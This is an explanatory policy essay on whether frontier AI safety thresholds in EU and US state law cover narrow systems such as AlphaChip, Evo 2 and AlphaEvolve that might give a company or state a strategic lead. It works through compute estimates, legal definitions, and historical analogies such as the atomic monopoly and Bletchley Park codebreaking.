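# Do frontier AI safety thresholds catch narrow systems that give strategic leverage?

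## Safety thresholds and narrow AI systems

A safety threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a level, set in advance, at which a developer takes on new duties to test a model, protect it from theft, or withhold it. Governments and AI companies have been writing such thresholds since 2023. Most apply to general models, which can do many different tasks, or to a short list of dangers, with biological weapons and cyberattacks near the top. They are less suited to narrow systems, which perform well in one field but cannot be used in most others. Some narrow systems might still give a company or a state a large advantage over its rivals.

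Suppose a company owns an AI system that only lays out computer chips, deciding where each block of circuitry goes on the silicon. Training it took little computation, the company has published nothing about it, and no competitor has anything like it. Its chips are faster than everyone else's and reach the factory months earlier. The system cannot write malware, advise on a pathogen or hold a conversation. But fast chips are used in weapons, codebreaking and the training of later AI models, so a long enough lead could in principle grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition if it chose to. Even if a real chip tool came near that, whether a regulator would hear of it would depend on how the thresholds are defined.

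### What thresholds measure

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe thresholds as preset values above which extra safety measures become necessary, and sort them by the quantity they use. The simplest quantity is training computation. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider whose general-purpose model passes it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and take cybersecurity measures (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). A developer can forecast training computation before training starts, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would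 use it only as a first filter.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do or help someone do. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic, sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This example comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Capability is a more direct measure of danger than computation, but somebody has to think of the danger first and then build a test for it.

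Outcome thresholds apply once a specified effect in the world has been measured. For example, a company might promise tighter security once its models double the pace of AI progress. The measurement comes only after the effect has begun, but it can detect the effect whatever kind of system caused it.

Some duties also depend on the size of the company. The California law requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a safety framework for its frontier models. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with less revenue would not have these duties, however capable its chip tool.

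Other industries often limit risk itself. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They think AI should eventually move in that direction, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough. For now, they recommend that companies use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

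Rules that test for compute before capability can miss narrow systems. In the European scheme, a general-purpose model normally has to pass a compute threshold before it is classified further by capability. California's law likewise defines a frontier model by computation, then requires large developers to check those models for catastrophic capabilities. A small model doesn't reach the capability test under either scheme, so even extraordinary capabilities would go unassessed.

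### Counting training computation

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind that computers perform on numbers with a decimal point. (FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, is a speed, and describes a chip.) For a language model the usual estimate is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, on which it trains. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four.

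Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include an annex on training compute. One of their examples, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the figure in the guidelines, which is about 1/130 of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 500 billion parameters to reach the threshold.

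The imaginary chip-layout system would use much less computation. If it has 100 million parameters and a billion training examples, each counted as a token, the rule gives 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 17 million times below the European threshold. The inputs are invented, and the rule is least reliable here because a system that learns by trial and error may use more computation to simulate its attempts than to adjust its parameters. Computation can also be estimated from hardware time. Another of the Commission's examples used 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for a total of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second. Even if the chip-layout estimate were a thousand times too low, the system would still be far below the threshold.

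Used this way, both methods cover only training and leave out the computation the owner later uses to run the model. That has become a serious omission. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

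### Narrow, general and specialised

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's paper on the scope of the first international summit on AI safety, defines narrow AI as AI designed for a specific task, whose learning will not automatically transfer to other tasks. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale so that people can adapt it to many uses. Most of today's general models fit this second definition.

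Many practical AI systems fit neither category. Builders of a specialised system start with a general model, then either fine-tune it for one field by training it further on a small, chosen set of data, or add software that applies it to one task. The model is the trained network, and the system is everything the builders assemble around it: instructions, tools, memory, and the program that selects the model's next prompt. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the same summit, calls such a program a scaffold. Its example is AutoGPT, a 2023 program that, without changing the language model GPT-4, had it break a goal into sub-tasks, hand them to other copies of itself and save the results.

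The discussion paper also notes that fine-tuning and better scaffolds can greatly improve a model's ability in one field at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training, which puts them within reach of many more people. So a specialised system can be much better at its task than the model it is built on, with barely any more training computation. Some researchers have wanted a separate category for systems between narrow and general AI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" class for AI that is expert at some skills and passable at the rest.

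Three real systems illustrate the categories. AlphaChip, from Google DeepMind, learns by trial and error to arrange the blocks on a chip's floor plan. It is the closest real counterpart to the imaginary system, and Google has used it to help design its own AI chips.

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms. General language models propose changes to a computer program, and an automatic scorer keeps the best versions. It counts as specialised because it applies general models to a narrow task.

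The Arc Institute in California and several partners built Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that can assess the effects of mutations and write new sequences. They trained it on genomes from across the tree of life, so it has broad uses within biology but none in other fields.

### Rating ability and breadth separately

*Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), separates how good an AI system is from how many things it is good at, a distinction that everyday talk of "advanced AI" does not make. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper's table has six levels of performance, most of them defined by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill, and separate columns for narrow and general systems at every level.

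| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (human workers online) |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
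| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

The last column is now dated. The narrow column has held up better, and its bottom row is the relevant one here. It puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, in the top class for performance, although AlphaFold does only one job. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps that rating, on the grounds that AlphaFold predicts these shapes more accurately than the most capable scientists. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman at virtually everything people care about, so it explicitly excludes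 AlphaFold. The two positions are compatible, but a regulator who waits for superintelligence in the second sense will not act on systems like AlphaFold, however many are built.

The table does not measure leverage, though. It puts Stockfish, a chess program, in the same cell as AlphaFold, although winning at chess has not shifted the balance of power. A regulator can infer from superhuman narrow performance that rivals cannot match the system with human effort alone, but not whether the task is valuable or how soon a rival could build the same system. Morris and colleagues raise a related worry about uneven ability, that a system which acquires strong chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning "may be a dangerous combination". That concern is about harm, and a chip-layout tool would not raise it.

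### How the official definitions treated narrow systems

The first international texts on frontier AI, drafted in 2023, addressed narrow systems. The British scope paper for the summit covered the most capable general-purpose models and, in some cases, "specific narrow AI" with potentially dangerous capabilities. The UK government reasonably argued that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, or how much risk might come from general AI using narrow AI as a tool. Its discussion paper, however, defined frontier AI as general-purpose only and set aside AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the image generator DALL·E 3, citing the paper's limited focus.

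In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union adopted the wider view. They agreed that the particular safety risks of the frontier arise from highly capable general-purpose models, and also from "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". This is the broadest wording on narrow systems in the main international texts, but it doesn't fit the chip case well, because it covers systems that could cause harm and a tool that makes its owner's chips better harms no one directly. The declaration names cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as domains of special concern. Someone would have to argue that a large shift in power is itself a harm, and there is little in the declaration to support that argument.

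Three months later, in February 2024, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) included a separate category for narrow systems, "highly capable narrow AI". It covered foundation models that perform a narrow set of tasks, normally within one field such as biology, at or beyond the level of the most advanced models of the day. The government expected such models to be superhuman at those tasks. Evo 2, which came out a year later, matches the description closely. AlphaChip matches it less well, since the paper's glossary describes foundation models as trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The government attached no duties to the category and aimed its proposals for new responsibilities at developers of highly capable general-purpose models.

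The commitments made at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, no longer covered narrow systems. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA document archive, defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can perform many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the time. It also states that every reference to AI in the commitments means frontier AI. Companies could define a threshold by capability, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other risk factors. A signatory could therefore set a threshold for strategic leverage, but the commitments would require it to apply that threshold only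 to its general-purpose systems.

Two small wording changes have the opposite effect. Koessler and colleagues noticed that the 2023 British definition referred to "today's most advanced models" and the Seoul text to "the most advanced models", so the bar now rises as the technology improves. The Seoul definition also includes "models or systems", while the British discussion paper mentioned only models. The second change could matter for AlphaEvolve. Its language models are general-purpose and plainly covered, and a company that took the commitments seriously would have some reason to assess what those models can do inside the scaffold. AlphaChip contains no general-purpose model, and the Seoul text does not cover it on any reading.

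Later documents have mostly followed Seoul. Bengio and colleagues limit their 2026 assessment, guided by more than 100 experts, to general-purpose AI. They quote the Bletchley sentence on risks at the frontier of AI but leave out its clause about narrow AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from a scientific meeting that May, explicitly excludes narrow systems, such as self-driving cars.

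## Deciding when an advantage is decisive

A regulator worried about the power that a secret chip-layout tool might give its owner needs to know how much power would be decisive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he uses it to mean a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". The United States has the world's largest economy and strongest armed forces, but it is far short of that.

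In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) proposed a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more. Sotala's reasoning supports taking narrow systems seriously, because an AI would not have to be superhuman at everything to be dangerous, only at a few "crucial capabilities" such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. How good it would have to be depends on the defences it meets.

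The choice between the two bars also affects which systems look dangerous, because the bars measure different things. A tool for designing pathogens might meet Sotala's bar without making its owner any stronger, since a pandemic would kill the owner's people too. A chip tool could move its owner some way towards Bostrom's bar without hurting anyone. Under Sotala's bar, the main worries are biology and cyberattacks, which existing thresholds already list, while hardly any narrow system comes close to meeting Bostrom's.

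In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add a useful category below Bostrom's decisive advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going too far. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that last restraint, and its rivals would be at its mercy. Only the monopoly is decisive in Bostrom's sense, but subnuclear dominance is still a change in power that a regulator would want to know about, and a single technology might conceivably deliver it.

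### How one ability could become general power

The slowest route runs through the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that once AI agents do much of a country's work, its workforce depends partly on how many AI chips it has. Anything that stretches those chips further would then add to national output. Forethought, a research organisation, asks whether such a lead could snowball. Its simplest model has each economy follow

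Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. In this model an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, because output pays for more AI labour, which produces more output. If country A starts out twice as large as country B, it also grows twice as fast. By the time A has grown tenfold, B has not quite doubled, and A is eleven times as large.

Trade weakens the argument because if the other countries trade with one another, they grow as a single bloc, and the leader then needs more than half of world output to pull away. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks the US share could reach 70% if AI raised it as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's. Copying is the harder objection, since a leader has to discover each technology, while followers can buy, steal or reverse-engineer it. Forethought tentatively concludes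 that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The model also assumes AI that automates both mental and physical work, whereas a narrow tool speeds up only one input.

A new weapon would give an advantage more quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Senate testimony by Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND, lists the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon" first. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's computer defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". Parts of that ability exist. *From AGI to ASI* cites an AI system that found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, all of a type that lets a user with limited access take over a machine. Defenders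 can use the same skill, as the patches show. Mitre's second problem is a slower, broader shift in military balances, such as the one between forces that hide and forces that look for them.

A mathematical breakthrough could crack the codes that protect secrets. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) compares the costs of searching for one. Having half a dozen specialists pursue each promising long-shot idea might cost a million dollars. An AI system can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for factoring large numbers, the problem on which much encryption rests, in minutes and for a few hundred dollars. This works because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors together, and it suits the kind of search that AlphaEvolve performs. The comparison covers only the cost of an attempt, and nobody knows how many attempts a breakthrough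 would take.

### The atomic monopoly and the codebreakers

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever built. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, several American hawks, some of them senior officers, wanted a preventive war before the American monopoly ended. So did Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, when the Soviet Union still had few means of striking back, said of such a war, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The idea never got past a strategy exercise.

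The American nuclear monopoly did not keep the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, and it did not stop the Soviet bomb project, which spies had supplied with American data. Nobody can know whether an all-out attack would have succeeded against the Soviet Union, which had just survived losing much of its western territory and millions of soldiers to Germany. It is therefore arguable whether the monopoly was decisive under Bostrom's definition, which considers what the holder is able to do but not what it is willing to do. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder might plausibly use it to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology. The monopoly does not meet that test.

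Codebreaking gave the Allies a lead in knowledge during the Second World War. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read German messages, including those enciphered on the Enigma machine, and so learned of orders and troop movements. An official history later credited them with shortening the war by two to four years. Harry Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley and became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, thought one to two years. According to a British Academy memoir of Hinsley, he called the work a "war-shortener" and denied that it was a "war winner". He believed that without the codebreaking, Rommel would have reached Alexandria, and German submarines would have caused serious shortages in Britain but not defeated it.

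John Ferris, who wrote the official history of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is more sceptical still. He told the BBC, in *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*, that "intelligence never wins a war on its own". Germany had the better of the codebreaking early in the Second World War because British communications were insecure. Yet Ferris doubts that Britain could have won the Falklands conflict of 1982 without GCHQ, which let commanders know within hours what orders the Argentine forces had received. Broken codes greatly helped a side that already had ships and troops in a close contest, but they could not replace those forces.

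### Could AI find the hidden missiles?

Nuclear weapons limit what all the other routes can achieve. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia on anything Russia regards as vital. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave this example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. Russia's protection is its secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Russia and China keep some of their missiles on trucks that move between hiding places, and every major nuclear power has missiles on submarines. A system that could find all these missiles would come closer to Bostrom's bar than faster chips or code-breaking would.

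The optimistic case for the finder rests on pattern recognition. To locate a submarine, machine learning could combine sonar, disturbances in the magnetic field around the steel hull, and satellite radar images of the submarine's faint surface wake. On land, it could sort through satellite pictures faster than any team of analysts and shrink the area an attacker would have to bomb.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the main obstacle to a disarming first strike has always been cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an opponent can add missiles for much less than the defender spends to stop them. But if AI took over most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, a country that struck first could afford enough interceptors to stop the missiles that survived its strike.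 The same savings would pay for fleets of radar and laser satellites and for underwater drones to follow each submarine. Pimpale expects AI to be able to reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that the other side would take countermeasures. A navy can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An army can stretch netting over roads, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones faster. None of this requires advanced AI. The attacker also has to find every target at once, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least 20 years.

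In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, so a leader would have to risk whole cities on the accuracy of a simulation. Even with perfect missile defence, he notes, an enemy might have smuggled a bomb in beforehand.

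Much of this disagreement depends on relative cost. Netting and decoys are cheap for anyone, but extra submarines are expensive, and a defender with worse AI might pay more for each new one than the attacker pays to track it. But for a narrow system, the sceptics have the stronger case. Pimpale's attacker needs AI that automates engineering across several fields, and must then use it to build several huge projects. A model that only tracked submarines would leave Russia's launchers and silos in place. Britain would be in a worse position because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

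Speed is the main reason for caution. For part of the 1960s to 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The Navy never came close to a disarming strike, but a sudden AI advance might open a wider gap. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The field would have made a century's progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol.

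A rival's fear of a technology can also do damage when the technology falls short. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whatever it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states use cyberattacks, or even bomb data centres, to sabotage any AI project they think could give a rival a strategic monopoly. A secret submarine-tracking programme could therefore provoke an attack years before it worked.

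### Converting a computing gain into months

Many narrow systems would help their owners mainly by making computing go further, with chips that run faster or algorithms that waste less. A percentage gain is hard to compare with a four-year nuclear monopoly, but a lead in months is easier. Suppose a tool multiplies its owner's effective computing power once by m, while computing power at the frontier grows G-fold every year. After t years a rival without the tool has grown by a factor of Gᵗ. It reaches the owner's present position when Gᵗ = m. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives

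lead time in months = 12 × ln(m) / ln(G)

*From AGI to ASI* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. With G = 4, a tool that makes computing 30% more effective (m = 1.3) gives its owner a lead of 12 × 0.262 / 1.386, or about 2.3 months. The owner's computation keeps growing too, so the rival stays 2.3 months behind until it copies the tool or finds a substitute.

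The fourfold growth figure leaves out better algorithms, which also help a rival catch up. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing grows about tenfold a year, a figure it gets by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, then rounding down. At that rate, a rival would close any given lead sooner than at fourfold growth.

| One-off gain (m) | Lead time if G = 4 | Lead time if G = 10 |
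|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 12 months |
| 256 times | 48 months | 29 months |

To give a lead as long as the atomic monopoly, which still did not prove decisive, a tool would have to multiply computing power by 256 at the slower growth rate and by 10,000 at the faster one.

A lasting rise in the growth rate, unlike a one-off gain, produces a lead that keeps growing. If the tool raised its owner's annual growth in computing power by a factor of 1.3, from fourfold to 5.2-fold, the owner would have 3.7 times as much computing power as its rival after five years and nearly 14 times as much after ten. The lead would lengthen by 2.3 months a year, reaching about 11 months after five years and 23 after ten. A one-off gain is easily mistaken for a lasting rise in growth. If a tool makes every new generation of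 chips 30% better than human designers would have made it, the gain is still one-off because the 30% does not build on itself. The gain would compound only if each improvement made the next one come sooner, for instance if better chips were used to train a better design tool.

More computing power does not translate evenly into more ability, either. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a standard formula for a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

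loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training computation, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that more computation cannot remove. Multiplying C by 1.3 shrinks the removable part by only 4%. Gundlach and colleagues therefore argue that even a company whose computing grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability. They are less sure about models that learn by trial and error or from their own output, because these models do more than imitate a fixed body of human text.

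Pruet and colleagues describe a contrary case. In a planning contest, a system that looks a few moves further ahead than its opponent can set traps the opponent cannot see. A small difference in computing might then matter a great deal if it came at the right search depth. The formula is good for comparing gains in computing, but it cannot capture such a jump.

### Where estimates go wrong

People often mistake a large improvement on past performance for leverage over rivals. Generous and colleagues calculate that finding nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds would have taken more than a century at the old rate of about 2,500 a year, and AI did it in a small fraction of that time. Whether this gives an advantage over rivals depends on what they can do now, and on whether any of the compounds makes better armour or a better battery. As of November 2025, the same three researchers knew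 of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they warned that another country would keep such a breakthrough secret.

Secrecy does not protect a lead for long if others can make the same discovery themselves. GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure communication between strangers online, and kept it secret, but outside researchers found and published the same idea years later. AI companies reveal more than GCHQ did. Forethought points out that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, the graph showing that longer thinking improved its answers was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. An estimate that assumes nobody will copy the tool is therefore an upper bound on the advantage's value.

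The most common omission is probably the work that has to happen outside the computer. A weapon design still needs materials, test ranges and factories, and no country can make advanced chips alone without a large loss of output. Even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. The armed forces then have to learn to use what they receive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well institutions absorb it.

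## Checking whether the law covers a narrow system

The frontier AI laws of Europe and the United States apply to a system when it contains a certain kind of model, built with enough computation by a certain kind of developer. They then require the developer to look for certain harms. The power a system gives its owner over rivals does not determine whether they apply. Anyone checking whether the laws cover a secret chip-layout tool should consider the definition of the model first, then the computation, the developer and the harms. If the tool doesn't meet the definition, the laws don't cover it, however large it is.

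### Is it the kind of model the law covers?

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three laws regulate "frontier models", which must be "foundation models". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the text that passed its first chamber, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". California's statute sets the same conditions. New York took its definition from California's almost word for word, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out.

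AlphaChip meets none of the law's criteria for a foundation model. Google DeepMind trained it on chip layouts, and it can produce only chip layouts. Evo 2 is harder to classify, because genomes from across the tree of life make a broad data set and biologists can adapt the model to many tasks. But it outputs only DNA, and the Arc Institute would have a good argument that this is not generality of output. The language models inside AlphaEvolve are foundation models on any reading of the law.

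The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 covered any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A narrow model could have qualified under either rule if it was expensive enough. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced the cost test and the distillation rule with California's definition, which requires generality.

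The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", meaning any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Since nobody can measure significant generality directly, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough indicator. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. PPC Land reports that training a billion-parameter model on a large data set takes roughly 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is low. An earlier working paper set it even lower, at 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

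Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a model below the indicator's compute figure can still count as general-purpose, and one above it can fall outside, depending on its generality, which the guidelines never define. The Commission gives weather modelling as an example of a task too narrow to count. It would also exclude a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech, because transcription is all the model does well. That model meets both parts of the indicator, since it generates text and has ten times the indicative compute. A chip-layout model of the same size would be easier to exclude, since it doesn't generate language at all. Neither does Evo 2, unless DNA counts as a language, as biologists sometimes treat it but the Commission does not.

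The Commission has since proposed changes to the Act in its "Digital Omnibus" of November 2025. For AI, the proposal would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and it would not change the definition of a general-purpose model. The high-risk rules cover narrow systems such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. But they protect the people whom a system assesses or endangers, and a chip-layout tool does not assess anyone.

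The definition is harder to apply to specialised systems. In AlphaEvolve, the law covers Google's Gemini models but little of the search program around them. If a start-up built its own AlphaEvolve on rented access to someone else's model, New York would not treat the start-up as a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the category excludes companies that only build applications on other developers' models. The European guidelines are slightly stricter. A company that modifies another's general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, though few companies fine-tune on anything like that scale.

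If a developer fine-tunes its own frontier model to specialise in, say, chip design, the original training still counts towards the total, so the specialised model will be over the compute threshold. It is debatable whether that model is still "designed for generality of output". But a fine-tuned model usually keeps most of its general abilities, so the developer would have trouble persuading a regulator that it had become only a chip-design tool.

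### Does it pass the compute line?

European law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and heavier duties apply above that threshold. The state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Cooley notes that New York's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so further training after the original run could push a model over the threshold.

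The Arc Institute and its partners trained the largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them a single letter of DNA. The usual rule gives

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Evo 2's estimated training compute is 22 times the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model, but less than a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold and about 1/45 of the American one. The estimate is approximate because the rule used to calculate it was made for ordinary language models, and Evo 2 has a different internal design. Only a large error would change which of these thresholds it crosses.

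For AlphaChip, hardware time is a better guide than parameters. Google's 2021 paper on the method, in *Nature*, described pre-training on 20 blocks of chip circuitry with 20 graphics processors for 48 hours. Each processor, of Nvidia's Volta generation, could perform at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Even at full speed throughout, which no real training run achieves, the total would be

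20 × 48 × 3,600 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The European compute threshold is about 23,000 times higher than the compute originally used to train AlphaChip. Google has since trained AlphaChip on more blocks, but only an enormous increase in compute would bring it to the threshold.

AlphaEvolve had no large training run of its own, because it uses Gemini models that were already trained. The computation it uses to propose and score programs doesn't count toward the European or American total, since neither includes use. Whether it crosses either threshold therefore depends on how much computation went into training Gemini. Google does not routinely publish that figure, but the research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the first Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. That is five times the European threshold and half the American one. Later Gemini models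 may well have passed both.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act tells it to consider factors including the model's size, training data, test scores, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. This is the most flexible power in any of these laws, but it covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission could designate a small chatbot with alarming abilities in chemistry but not AlphaChip.

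California has no such power, and the omission was deliberate. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill's backers narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, removing foundation models below the compute line and the Attorney General's power to adjust some of the definitions by regulation. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. This finding shows that lawmakers foresaw dangerous small general models, but nothing in it suggests they had narrow ones in mind.

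### Is the developer large enough, and who uses the system?

All three states reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer" with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Backers of California's law first proposed $100 million and raised the figure as another concession. Smaller frontier developers still have some duties. In New York, for example, they must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. The European rules on general-purpose models have no revenue threshold.

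High revenue alone doesn't bring a company's narrow systems under the state laws. Google earns hundreds of times the $500 million threshold, but AlphaChip is still not covered, because a large frontier developer's duties concern its frontier models. A large company therefore doesn't have to mention its narrow systems, however many it owns. Some researchers would regulate companies instead of models, which would change this.

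Keeping a model internal has different legal consequences in the EU and the US. The European duties on a model generally begin when its provider places it on the EU market. A recital in the Act makes an exception for a provider's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used a model to design the chips it sells could hardly claim this exception, because the design is essential to the product, but a firm that kept a general model for internal research might. The American laws also cover internal use. New York's amended act, for example, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, so a frontier model is not exempt merely because it has not been released to customers.

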